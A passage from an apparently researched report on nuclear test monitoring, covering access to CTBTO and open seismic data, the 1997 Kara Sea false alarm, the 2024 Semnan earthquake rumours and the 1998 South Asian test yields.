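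Access to the most important countries is much better than it was in the 1960s. Ringler and colleagues list 11 GSN stations in Russia and 10 in China, including one at Urumqi, within regional range of Lop Nor. Ten of the Russian stations are in places where the Joint Seismic Program was already operating or installing equipment in 1993. In Kazakhstan, which remained closed to permanent American stations in the 1980s, the Kazakhstan National Data Centre lists three open stations. One is at Borovoye and another is at Kurchatov, the formerly restricted town that served the Semipalatinsk test site. Both places have had new stations since 2019.

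A listed station may not be sending data. Stations can break down, and those in Russia and China depend on the cooperation of governments whose tests they might record. The lists do not show outages or late deliveries, so anyone who wants to know whether Urumqi was recording on a particular day has to look for that day's data in the archive.

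## The test-ban treaty's own network and who may see its data

The International Monitoring System (IMS) sends its recordings to a separate archive in Vienna, which now covers about 30 years. All 187 governments that have signed the test-ban treaty may search it. Outsiders can see parts of it, but how they get access depends on the station.

The treaty lists every facility by type and location: 321 stations in total, and 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples. They are spread over 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number that had met the technical requirements for certification by the end of that year:

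| Type of facility | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 337 | 307 |

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, gave the same total in a February 2026 statement, which Kazakhstan's national data centre (KNDC) posted on its site. The CTBTO runs the network provisionally because the treaty still needs nine ratifications to enter into force.

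The seismic stations are mainly for detecting underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up pressure waves in the air that are too low-pitched to hear. Radionuclide stations filter radioactive particles from the air, and only these stations can show that an explosion was nuclear. Half of them are also due to measure xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test when other products stay trapped. Of the 40 planned xenon systems, 26 were certified at the end of 2025.

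A certified station may still be out of order. All 11 hydroacoustic stations are certified, but by 2022 one of the two groups of sensors at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, had not worked for many years, according to *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022). The CTBTO scheduled a repair for 2026.

The 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously. The 120 auxiliary stations have similar instruments but send data only on request, usually to refine the location of an event that primary stations have already detected. The CTBTO covers the running costs of primary stations, while host countries pay to operate and maintain auxiliary ones. This arrangement works where an established network looks after the station, but it works badly for isolated stations in developing countries. The European Union and several governments now support these isolated stations.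 Two auxiliary stations in Indonesia and the one at Borovoye in Kazakhstan resumed operations in 2025.

### From the station to the governments

A station authenticates its data so that recipients can tell whether anyone has altered them. The data then travel over satellite and internet links to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. About 90 per cent of stations deliver their data within 30 seconds, according to Auer and Prior. In 2025 the links carried 36 gigabytes a day.

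The IDC's software groups signals into events more than once, producing three automatic lists in succession, because sound in the air or the ocean can arrive long after the seismic waves. Analysts start work from the third list. In 2025 the signatory states' technical working group approved a change under which analysts will start instead from a list made by NET-VISA, a program that uses Bayesian statistics to estimate which events best explain the signals across the whole network.

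The analysts' finished list is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. According to a conference poster by Qorbani, from 1999 to 2023 the software proposed 1.27 million events, the analysts' fuller working list held 945,000, and the bulletin included 760,000. A government that reads only the bulletin therefore misses about 185,000 events that analysts had examined and kept.

The IDC then applies standard criteria to each event in the bulletin and screens out those that appear to be natural, such as very deep earthquakes, or to come from non-nuclear human activity. The remaining events form the screened bulletin. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, expect it to keep 65 to 70 per cent of the reviewed events. It is therefore not a list of suspected nuclear tests, and an event can stay in it merely because its signals were too weak for the criteria to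 apply.

Governments receive the data through national data centres, some of which are academic institutions. The Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies' *National Data Centre (NDC) for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)* records that the foreign minister designated its School of Cosmic Physics as Ireland's centre. Other states have had no working centre. In 2011, CTBTO figures showed 120 member states using their access. Since 2022 the organisation has run a programme to close this gap, and 17 states have set up or revived a national centre.

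### What governments receive and what they may pass on

The treaty text (CTBTO, 2023) gives every member state an equal right to all the data, raw and processed, whatever its wealth or technical skill. The standard bulletins are free. A government can also give the IDC its own screening criteria to apply automatically to every bulletin, and keep the results as its own product. If it requests expert analysis of a particular event, the result also counts as its product, but every other member may see it.

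These arrangements keep the CTBTO from having an official opinion about any event. The treaty leaves the final judgement to the member states, and the IDC's staff follow this rule strictly. *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) quotes Randy Bell, then the centre's director, as saying, "We don't decide whether an event is nuclear or non-nuclear in nature."

Two clauses of the treaty affect what data a government may share. Article II requires it to treat as confidential any data it receives "in confidence" from the organisation, and to use them only in connection with its rights and duties under the treaty. Article IV provides that nothing in the treaty restricts the international exchange of data for scientific purposes. *The Hydroacoustic Network* gives the first clause as the reason IMS data are, in general, closed to the public. The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of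 America support the broadest interpretation of the second, with open distribution to all potential users, in AGU's *Position Statement on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which they last reaffirmed in 2022. The wording allows both readings because it does not settle whether a state receives an ordinary seismogram in confidence.

The treaty makes a host country the owner and operator of its monitoring stations, so the country does not need the CTBTO's data to publish what its instruments recorded.

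### The open prototype of the 1990s

Before the data centre in Vienna took over, anyone could follow this work. A group of government experts had been testing ways to exchange seismic data since the 1980s. In one trial they ran four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, and found the results so hard to reconcile that they decided to use a single centre. The Arlington centre became the prototype, and from 1 January 1995 it processed recordings from around the world every day. By February 2000 its bulletins contained 99,212 events. Over 50 countries took part.

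North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* lists what the prototype center released and when. Its web page was open to all from January 1995. The bulletin came out within 48 hours at first, then within two to five days after analysts stopped working weekends in 1996. Users could request bulletins and the underlying data by e-mail, or subscribe to receive them automatically. From 1997 the center also issued a bulletin with measurements that help tell explosions from earthquakes, and in 1999 it put maps of its detection threshold on the web.

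The public earthquake agencies benefited at once. The US Geological Survey began using the prototype's readings in 1995, and the number of events with a body-wave magnitude in its bulletin jumped that year. The International Seismological Centre in Britain, which collects readings from agencies worldwide, discovered fewer events itself because the prototype had already detected them, especially in the southern oceans, where stations are sparse.

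The Vienna centre took responsibility for the data and bulletins on 20 February 2000. On 14 April the prototype centre moved everything produced after that date to a secure web server, and a week later it restricted e-mail requests for the same material. The data now came from an organisation with member states and confidentiality rules rather than from an experiment. The restrictions were not technically necessary, since the prototype centre had served the public for five years with the same software, which the Vienna centre was taking over in stages.

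### What outsiders can still get

Kamal Abdelrahman of King Saud University reports that part of the Reviewed Event Bulletin still reaches the public within a few days on the website of the International Seismological Centre, where its events are labelled "IDC". The centre takes much longer to publish its own fully checked bulletin. In August 2026 it had reviewed events only up to August 2024. An outsider can therefore often learn the time, place and magnitude of an event located by the treaty's network soon after it happens, but will not find the waveform data on the website.

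Researchers can get waveform data from closed stations mainly through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), which gives free access under contract. Under the conditions on CTBTO's *vDec* page, applicants must normally be organisations and must describe a scientific project that the CTBTO considers viable. Everyone taking part must sign a confidentiality contract. No more than three named people may request data, and only for the period and region the study needs. Researchers may publish their findings but may not publish the raw data or pass them on.

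The policy behind these contracts, CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), excludes the screened bulletins and any IDC products for specific verification cases. Researchers must send the organisation an advance copy of each publication. It checks that the text is confined to scientific achievements and has five working days to object. If it does not reply, the researchers may publish.

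vDEC suits a study of whales or of the upper atmosphere well enough. It is a poor way to check an accusation of nuclear testing. The data come from the archive and not in near real time, and the application and contract add to the delay. A reader who doubts the published result cannot download the same recordings and repeat the work without obtaining a contract too. Few people use the scheme. The CTBTO was already appealing for more scientists, particularly from developing countries, in *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015). At the end of 2025 it had 28 active contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries.

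The CTBTO now also supplies data to tsunami warning centres under separate agreements, and the centres use the data in their own forecasts to judge whether an earthquake is likely to cause a tsunami. Bell recalled that some governments had feared any use of the data beyond test monitoring, but that this changed soon after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people. In 2025 Peru became the 22nd country to sign one of these agreements, which do not make the recordings public.

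The nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011 put more pressure on the rules. Each day the CTBTO sent its member states the fallout readings from its radionuclide stations, but it had no mandate to release them to the public, according to Scientific American's *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*. It agreed to share them with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization. Austria decided to publish its own summaries and forecasts, though not the data themselves, and the public could soon watch animated models of the plume that drew on the network's analysis, as CJR's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013) recounts. Later that year, an issue of the CTBTO's own magazine, *A comprehensive ban on all nuclear explosions* (2011), carried an article on Fukushima and the need for an open data policy.

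### Stations in both systems

The IMS shares some stations with open networks. The GSN stations that send data to Vienna belong to the treaty's auxiliary network, and the same recordings go to the public archive. Borovoye is likewise both an open station and auxiliary station number 57.

Some governments also publish data from stations they built for the treaty. Since 2014, data from the hydroacoustic stations on Australian, British and American territory have been open to everyone through the archive that IRIS set up. These are five of the network's 11 hydroacoustic stations and include the one at Diego Garcia. Geoscience Australia publishes seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound recordings in one open collection, part of which also meets Australia's obligations to the CTBTO.

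Where a treaty station is closed, an open station nearby may serve as a substitute. *The Hydroacoustic Network* reviews all 11 hydroacoustic stations for such substitutes. Two closed coastal stations, in Canada and Guadeloupe, have open seismometers so near that the recordings should be almost identical once an analyst corrects for differences between the instruments. Keeping those two stations closed therefore conceals very little. The coastal stations at Socorro in Mexico and Flores in Portugal seem to have no open seismometer that close.

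This patchwork makes it hard for outsiders to know which data they are missing. The CTBTO's public map shows where the stations are, but not which data are open or where to find them. To learn that, a user has to compare the station lists of several organisations, as that study did.

### What the restricted network adds

The treaty network's most important addition is its arrays. Many of its primary seismic stations are arrays, while GSN stations are single sites. An open seismometer next to an array can confirm that the ground moved, but it is much worse than the array at picking out weak signals and measuring their direction.

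Wake Island in the Pacific has a GSN seismometer and two treaty arrays, each with three underwater microphones about 2 kilometres apart. Data from both kinds of station are open, so they can be compared directly. The P wave from North Korea's largest nuclear test, in September 2017, reached the island, 4,300 kilometres away, in 7 minutes and 25 seconds. The seismometer recorded it clearly, and so did all six microphones, because the wave passed from the rock into the water.

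The small delays between the microphones gave the wave's speed and direction. A sound wave in water moves at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so it takes up to 1.3 seconds to cross 2 kilometres. The signal from the test swept across the sensors about ten times faster, so it had come up from the rock below. It arrived from a bearing of about 300 degrees, the direction of the North Korean test site. Two minutes later the northern array, but not the seismometer, picked up a second wave that had bounced off the Earth's core.

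This explosion was so large that no one needed the arrays to detect it. The arrays matter more for small events, when a single station may record only a faint signal from an unknown location.

The other technologies are even harder to replace. Underwater arrays cost far more than seismometers on land, and the noble-gas detectors can provide evidence that no seismic network can. The treaty also deliberately spreads its stations around the world. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Oleson that the IMS was present "in every neighborhood", though countries had denser networks of their own in the regions they cared about.

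The two American scientific societies say the completed seismic network can detect events of magnitude 4 or larger anywhere in the world, which they equate with a yield of roughly a kiloton. That yield estimate is cautious, since the formula for eastern Kazakhstan gives about a quarter of a kiloton for magnitude 4. Open stations can lower the detection threshold in regions where they are dense, so using both systems is more effective than using either alone.

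### The argument over opening the data

The CTBTO restricts access mainly because the data belong to its member states, as its page on the *International Data Centre* stresses. The network also depends on the goodwill of its hosts. Of the 89 host countries, only 50 have signed a formal agreement or arrangement with the organisation about their stations, and 42 of these are in force. A government might be slower to install or repair a station if it expected the recordings to appear on the internet.

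This explains why the CTBTO cannot decide on its own to publish everything, but not why so few hosts publish their own data, as Australia, Britain and the United States have done for their hydroacoustic stations. If each host decides whether to publish, a government with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

The second argument for restriction is that the CTBTO would become a party to every dispute if it started to pronounce on suspicious events. William Potter, who directs a non-proliferation research centre in California, attributes the organisation's standing to its technical rather than political character. Bell argued, in a similar vein, that although the United States has far better monitoring of its own than most countries, international data are still useful to it in diplomacy because other governments trust them. But seismograms can be released without passing judgement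 on them, as EarthScope does every day when it publishes recordings without offering any view on what caused them.

Outsiders may also misread the data. The policy on research contracts implies this concern by withholding the screened bulletins even from researchers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The concern is reasonable for those bulletins. On a typical day the screened bulletin would contain dozens of events that the standard tests had not ruled out, and a journalist or a hostile government could present any of them as a possible nuclear test. The concern is much less persuasive for the recordings themselves. Misreadings will happen anyway, because open stations record many of the same events, and more data would help other seismologists correct them. In the 1980s dispute over Soviet yields, academics used public recordings to expose an error made by a government agency with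 secret data.

The two sides hardly disagree on the scientific benefits. Robert Woodward and Katrin Hafner of IRIS made the case for openness at the CTBTO's own conference. In *The Value of Open Data from Globally Distributed Geophysical Instrumentation Networks* (2021), they pointed out that seismologists had designed the open networks to study earthquakes and the Earth's interior, and that other researchers later used them to study landslides, glaciers, wildfires and the climate. They attributed this wider use to the data being completely unrestricted and well documented. The CTBTO agrees that outside use helps it. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science*, a conference abstract about vDEC, argues that having many scientists work on the data improves their quality and leads to better monitoring algorithms. Bell acknowledged that sharing served his own work, since what was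 noise to him might be someone else's signal, and a better method of finding that signal would help him look for smaller explosions. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025) reports that, at the CTBTO's 2025 conference, the head of its monitoring division again encouraged scientists to use the data through vDEC.

They disagree about whether access under a contract is open enough. A researcher with free software can find out within seconds whether an event left a visible signal at an open station, but must submit a project proposal and sign a confidentiality contract to find out the same for a closed one. Few people will go to that trouble to follow up a hunch, which is how checks of other people's claims often begin.

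The last argument is about trust. AGU and its partner society count independent scientists as a third layer of monitoring, alongside the treaty's network and governments' own systems. Restricted data can reassure governments about one another, which is an achievement because a country with no monitoring system of its own no longer has to take the word of the United States or Russia. But when the CTBTO's head announces what the network did or did not detect, as he did in February 2026, most people outside government can check the statement only against whatever the open stations recorded.

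## Earthquakes mistaken for tests: the Kara Sea in 1997 and Iran in 2024

On 16 August 1997 stations across northern Europe recorded a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Two days later the CIA told senior US officials that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon there. Seismologists soon placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and most of them concluded that it was an earthquake. In October 2024 social media users claimed that an earthquake in northern Iran was a nuclear test. Open stations had recorded both the Iranian earthquake and the 1997 event.

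### The alert of August 1997

The CIA had some reason to suspect a test. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that the head of Russia's atomic energy ministry had recently visited the site, and that American satellites had photographed test equipment going into the ground, with cables leading to nearby buildings. An intelligence analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for that of past tests. The US Air Force ordered a plane to fly downwind on the 14th to look for radioactivity, and it found none. The seismic event then occurred close to 5 a.m. at the site, and past Russian tests had also taken place close to the hour.

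Russia said it was carrying out weapons experiments that involved no nuclear fission. In such subcritical experiments, chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a chain reaction. The test-ban treaty permits them, and the United States carried out two in Nevada that year. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) points out that preparations for a subcritical experiment are nearly identical to those for a nuclear test. Satellite pictures therefore could not show which was under way.

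The prototype of the treaty's data centre had computed a location at sea about an hour after the event. On 18 August, the CIA assembled about ten specialists, who discarded the signals from the Russian and Swedish stations because they considered the sensors badly calibrated. The remaining data indicated that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

One of the remaining stations was FINES, in southern Finland, which is almost equally far from the test site and from the event in the Kara Sea. The lag between P and S waves indicates an event's distance but not its direction, so at FINES the new event had nearly the same lag as the last Soviet nuclear test, on 24 October 1990. Van der Vink and colleagues attribute much of the mistake to this coincidence and to the decision to leave out other stations.

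The alert to policymakers omitted even the specialists' doubts. It stated that the event had occurred at the test site and gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian explosion, an error that intelligence officials later said they could not explain. On 20 August the United States protested to the Russian government. The *Washington Times* reported the suspicion on 28 August, and the same day a Pentagon spokesman confirmed a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range, according to Cerniello's *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site*. The spokesman said the government had reached no conclusion.

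### Placing the event under the sea

The nearest treaty station, the ARCESS array in northern Norway, was out of action after a power surge. KEV, a nearby open station in northern Finland that belongs to the GSN, served as a substitute. It had also recorded earlier nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya.

*Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) compares KEV's recordings of the August event and the 1990 test. The lag between P and S waves was about eight seconds longer for the August event. At roughly 12 kilometres per second of lag, that puts the event about 96 kilometres farther from KEV than the test site is. Richards and Kim give a difference of 79 kilometres, with the event 1,127 kilometres from KEV and the test site 1,048. The exact difference depends on the wave speeds, but an event at the test site would have had the same lag as the 1990 test, so the August event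 happened somewhere else.

Hartse, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, made the same comparison in *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* and concluded that the event was at least 80 kilometres east of the test site. KEV alone could not give a complete location, so Hartse added data from KBS, a GSN station on Spitsbergen. The two stations placed the event beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres southeast of the site. Two open stations and their archives were enough to refute the alert's central claim.

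Analysts with more data got similar results. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, worked with a Russian centre on the Kola Peninsula and collected recordings from the Finnish national network and other stations outside the treaty system. On 21 August, NORSAR seismologist Frode Ringdal told the Pentagon by fax that the event was offshore and at least 100 kilometres from the test site. A classified US Air Force study of 4 September put the distance at 130 kilometres.

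The sea there is about 400 metres deep. Richards and Kim argued that nobody could credibly have carried out a nuclear test in such a place without a huge drilling operation, underwater sound signals or radioactivity. US intelligence looked for evidence of all three and found none.

### Earthquake or explosion

Some kinds of explosion were still possible at sea, so seismologists also examined the waves. At KEV the P/S ratio, the strength of P waves relative to S waves, was lower for the August event than for past nuclear explosions, as expected for an earthquake. Richards and Kim had no earthquake recordings from KEV for comparison, but Hartse included earthquakes from the wider region. Above 4 cycles a second, the August event's P/S ratios were similar to those of the earthquakes and well separated from those of nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya and elsewhere in northern Eurasia.

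NORSAR's scientists were more cautious. In *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues (1997) called the P/S ratio inconclusive. They also could not find the event's surface waves, so they could not compare its surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes. They found no evidence of an explosion and thought the offshore location suggested an earthquake, but they drew no firm conclusion.

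Seismologists examining the Spitsbergen array's recordings by eye found a second event, of magnitude 2.6, from the same place a little more than four hours after the first. Recordings from Amderma, a Russian station south of Novaya Zemlya, arrived weeks later and showed two very similar signals that differed about tenfold in size. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, whereas Richards and Kim judged that any aftershock of a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. The prototype centre's bulletin omitted the second event because it was too small to meet the centre's criteria.

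Seismologists could also compare the 1997 event with an earthquake that had occurred nearby on 1 August 1986. That earthquake had looked suspicious too, and early attempts to identify it from regional recordings failed. *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya* (Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall, 1989) used P waves recorded at distant stations to show that it was an earthquake 24 kilometres down, much deeper than anyone has drilled. British government scientists told the Pentagon on 11 September 1997 that the new event had a similar location and mechanism to the 1986 earthquake.

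The 1986 earthquake also helped to correct the magnitude. The prototype centre's bulletin gave mb 3.9, the average of two stations, but stations in Scandinavia tend to record unusually large amplitudes. In *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997), Lynn Sykes compared the two earthquakes at the same three stations. The 1997 event had about a tenth of the amplitude of the 1986 one, which had a corrected magnitude of 4.26, and Sykes obtained 3.25. Had it been an explosion, the usual formula for Novaya Zemlya would give

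log₁₀(Y) = (3.25 − 4.30) / 0.75 = −1.4

or about 40 tons. Sykes's own figure was 50 tons. The uncorrected magnitude of 3.9 gives about 290 tons, within the range of 100 to 1,000 tons that Pentagon officials gave the *Washington Times*. Other estimates of the magnitude were 3.5 and 3.6. A spokesman for the Russian ministry, who correctly described the event as natural, told the environmental group Bellona (1997) that it had reached only 1 to 2 on the Richter scale, which is far too low.

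The depth remained uncertain for longer. One argument in the *Washington Times* against the event being an earthquake was that monitoring equipment had shown a depth of zero. Sykes explained that analysts had fixed the depth at zero because no station was close enough to measure it. In *Comparison of location procedures*, Schweitzer and Kennett (2002) re-read the recordings from 23 stations and concluded that the event was at least 10 kilometres deep, most likely 20 to 30. They could determine the depth only by using both the P and S arrivals at Amderma, which was not a treaty station. They also found no sign of the reverberations that the gas bubble from an underwater explosion typically causes. NORSAR published the study, which largely removes the doubts the institute had expressed in 1997.

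### How the official position changed

US officials had the corrected location within days, but their statements did not consistently reflect it. Smith and Sykes give most of the following sequence:

| Date in 1997 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August | Prototype data centre | At sea |
| 18 August | CIA alert | Probable nuclear test at the Russian site |
| 21 August | NORSAR, in a fax to the Pentagon | At sea, at least 100 km from the site |
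| 28 August | Pentagon spokesman | "Explosive characteristics", no conclusion yet |
| Early September | CIA-led committee, in secret | At sea, unrelated to activity at the site |
| 4 September | Air Force study, in secret | Probably an earthquake |
| Late September | Defense Special Weapons Agency | "Unresolved" |
| 17 October | Robert Bell, National Security Council | More likely than not an explosion |
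| 4 November | CIA | Not nuclear, but could be an explosion or an earthquake |

The prototype data centre could have publicly cleared up some of the confusion. Its director was due to present its analysis at a scientific meeting on 25 September and to say that the event was most likely an earthquake. Defense Department officials objected, and the talk was withdrawn. An official involved told Smith that the problem was timing and not censorship.

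The final statement, the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), summarised the findings of a four-member panel. It said that the event was "almost certainly not associated with" the activity at the test site, but that experts could not tell from the seismic data whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. One of the four was Eugene Herrin, a physicist who had long chaired the military's main seismological advisory panel. Two weeks earlier the *Washington Post* had quoted him as saying that the event was unambiguously an earthquake. The statement does not explain why its conclusion differed from his. One intelligence official had told Smith that the agency hesitated because it had few recordings of earlier earthquakes in the area.

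The panel took the episode as proof that very small tests are hard to identify. Richards and Kim concluded instead that monitors could cover the Russian test site down to magnitude 3 or lower. The evidence supports a position between the two. Outsiders correctly located a magnitude 3.5 event with the best treaty station out of service, but Ringdal and colleagues still found it difficult to classify, even though seismologists had many past explosions in the region to compare it with.

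The panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had conducted experiments related to nuclear weapons at the test site in mid-August, but seismic recordings could not confirm Russia's statement that no fission had taken place. A subcritical experiment produces no significant seismic signal, and neither would a nuclear energy release equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT. American suspicions of very small Russian tests continued, and in June 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency stated that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*.

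### The Semnan earthquake of October 2024

At 19:15 UTC on 5 October 2024, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake struck Semnan province in northern Iran, roughly 110 kilometres southeast of Tehran. Many people expected Israel to attack Iran that week. *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation* (Fernando, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) traces what followed on the platform X.

The earliest post that Fernando and colleagues found appeared at 19:26 and was accurate. At 19:32 another user suggested that an Israeli strike had caused the shaking, and at 19:38 someone called it a nuclear test. Meanwhile, the European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre's automatic system, which detects sudden surges in online activity about earthquakes, had reported an earthquake in Tel Aviv. Fernando and colleagues infer that Israelis who had just heard about Iran were searching for news, and that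 the system registered the surge as a local earthquake. Some users then interpreted the two reported earthquakes as an exchange of attacks.

Within a day, people were posting a seismogram as proof of a test. It came from Garni in Armenia, an open GSN station, but it showed the wrong event, a small local one about seven hours earlier. Some posts attributed the analysis to unnamed "Armenian scientists", but Fernando and colleagues could find no trace of them. Many posts also claimed that the recording lacked a compressional (P) wave. It does have one, and a missing P wave would be evidence against an explosion. Because Garni's data are open, Fernando and colleagues could download the recording for the right time and show the mistake.

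The published depth of 10 kilometres caused more confusion. Like the depth of zero in 1997, it was a default value that analysts use when they cannot measure the depth. Some users thought 10 kilometres was too shallow for an earthquake, and others took it as a sign of a very advanced weapons programme. A few realised that the depth was unreliable and argued that a test near the surface was therefore possible. The depth data could not rule that out, but other evidence identified the source as an earthquake.

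### What the public recordings showed

Fernando and colleagues used surface waves recorded at 22 stations around the world to calculate a moment tensor, which describes the forces at the source. The tensor matched a reverse fault, in which compression pushes one block of rock up over another. Geologists would expect this kind of earthquake in northern Iran, where the Arabian plate is pushing against the Eurasian plate.

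In the moment tensor of a pure explosion, the three outward-force terms are equal and positive, and the shear terms are zero. For the Semnan event, the outward-force terms were 1.14, −1.92 and 0.79, and the largest shear term was 4.38 ± 0.48, all in units of 10²² dyne-centimetres. The standard method requires the outward-force terms to sum to zero, so it could not measure a small explosive component, but an explosion alone would not have produced so large a shear term.

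The P/S ratio was less helpful. Its median was 1.17, which is high for an earthquake but still within the known range. An analyst who used only this ratio might have found the event suspicious. Three other events in the same area also had variable and sometimes high ratios, which suggests that the local geology is the cause. Coverage was also limited, with no open data from within five degrees (about 550 kilometres) and almost all the regional stations to the northeast.

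On 9 October, four days after the earthquake, the CTBTO (2024) reported that more than 25 of its stations had recorded the event, which it measured at mb 4.2, and that similar earthquakes had occurred in the area in August 2015 and January 2018. Fernando and colleagues obtained a very similar moment tensor for the 2015 earthquake, but the 2018 recordings were too noisy for a stable result. The CTBTO statement contains a small error, in that it places a second earthquake on 5 October in Semnan province but gives coordinates about 500 kilometres away.

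The statement called both events earthquakes, although the CTBTO usually leaves its member states to judge the nature of an event. People outside government could not inspect most of the recordings behind this conclusion, but they could compare it with data from the open stations, which supported it.

### The rumours of June 2025

On 20 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, another earthquake struck Semnan, and people again suggested it was a nuclear test. NDTV's *Earthquake Of Magnitude 5.1 Hits Iran, Sparks Theories Of Nuclear Testing* (2025) noted that the earthquake was near an Iranian space and missile complex. Earthquake Tracker (2025), which copies the USGS catalogue, gives a reviewed magnitude of 4.9 and places it about 12 kilometres from the 2024 earthquake.

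The rebuttal came sooner this time, about five hours after the earthquake. Shafaq News' *Experts dismiss Iran nuclear test rumors after Alborz earthquake* (2025) quoted Ali Ramthan, a seismologist at the University of Sumer in Iraq, who identified the event as a reverse-fault earthquake recorded by 149 stations. The USGS used 161 stations for its final location, the nearest of them more than 500 kilometres away.

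### Whether the corrections reached anyone

In 1997 the correction quickly reached some of the small group of US officials who most needed it. Ringdal's fax was in the office of Ralph Alewine, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear treaty programmes, a week before the *Washington Times* quoted Alewine on the event's explosive characteristics. Yet in mid-October Bell, at the National Security Council, still thought an explosion was more likely. One reason was that agencies shared information poorly. Sykes adds that once the accusation had gone up the chain of command, senior officials found it hard to say that it was false. He also believes that the leakers wanted to discredit the test-ban treaty, which President Clinton sent to the Senate that September, but he offers little direct evidence of this motive.

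The wider public heard the correction late. The *Washington Post* reported the mistake on its front page on 20 October, nine weeks after the event. The CIA's statement two weeks later was marked for use only in response to questions. By Sykes's count, US defence officials had described four of the five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 as suspicious or problematic, and the press did not report the studies that later identified them as earthquakes. One of these, in January 1996, had a magnitude of only 2.4 and was more than 200 kilometres from the test site.

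In 2024 no government had to withdraw an accusation, but the audience was much larger and harder to reach with corrections. The false alert for Tel Aviv received more than 140,000 views, while the notice that it was probably wrong, posted 15 minutes later, received fewer than 20,000. The most viewed post making false claims about a test had over 30,000 views, and the CTBTO's post had fewer than 5,000. View counts do not measure what people believed. Some accurate information was also widely seen, since the European-Mediterranean centre's post about the Iranian earthquake had more than 120,000 views, but it appeared too early to answer the rumour.

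Many English-language news outlets, especially in India, repeated the speculation or reprinted the wrong seismogram without consulting a seismologist. Persian-language outlets mostly reported the event accurately, whatever their politics, because they relied on the Iranian Seismological Centre and interviewed local experts. Some rebuttals also contained errors. Check Your Fact's *Did Iran Conduct a Nuclear Test That Triggered An Earthquake?* (2024) rightly called the claim unfounded and mocked a post that measured the earthquake on the "reactor scale", but it presented the default depth of 10 kilometres as a USGS measurement.

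Fernando and colleagues recommend that agencies label such depths "unconstrained", publish moment tensors for smaller earthquakes and answer rumours within hours. The first change would take almost no effort. The other two would take up analysts' time, and a moment tensor computed hastily from poor data could start another rumour.

Governments seem to have accepted the CTBTO's finding. Its head, Robert Floyd, said at the United Nations in April 2026 that countries "breathed a sigh of relief" when they heard it. He was still rebutting social media claims about the 2024 earthquakes, as Abdulla reports in *UN nuclear watchdog admits it can't catch every nuclear test*.

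## Checking announced tests: India and Pakistan in 1998, North Korea from 2006 to 2017

India announced five nuclear tests in May 1998, and Pakistan responded by announcing six. North Korea announced six between 2006 and 2017. An announcement does not establish how many explosions there were, how large they were or exactly where they took place, and a government that wants to impress its rivals has a reason to exaggerate. India and Pakistan gave yields, which seismologists could compare with public recordings. Outsiders have no measured yields for the North Korean tests and have had to estimate them from the seismic waves.

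### What India and Pakistan announced

Indian scientists said that on 11 May 1998 they had fired three devices at the same moment in two deep shafts about a kilometre apart at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The largest was a 43-kiloton thermonuclear device. They reported two much smaller explosions on 13 May. Van der Vink and colleagues set the announcements of both countries against the seismic evidence:

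| Date in 1998 | Explosions announced | Total yield announced | Magnitude (mb) | Seismic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May, India | 3 | about 55 kt | 5.2 | 12 kt |
| 13 May, India | 2 | 0.8 kt | no signal | at most 0.1 kt |
| 28 May, Pakistan | 5 | 40–45 kt | 4.6 | 10 kt |
| 30 May, Pakistan | 1 | 15–18 kt | 4.3 | 5 kt |

The estimate for 11 May spanned 5 to 25 kilotons because nobody outside India had a reliable calibration for Pokhran. Other American seismologists reached similar figures. *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran* (Sikka, Roy and colleagues, 1998), a reply from India's nuclear weapons scientists, quotes 9 to 16 kilotons from Barker and colleagues in *Science* (1998) and 10 to 15 from Terry Wallace, then at the University of Arizona. *Physics Today* (1998) reported 15 to 25 kilotons from the US weapons laboratories. It also quoted an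 analyst at a London verification institute who thought the readings were fairly consistent with India's claims.

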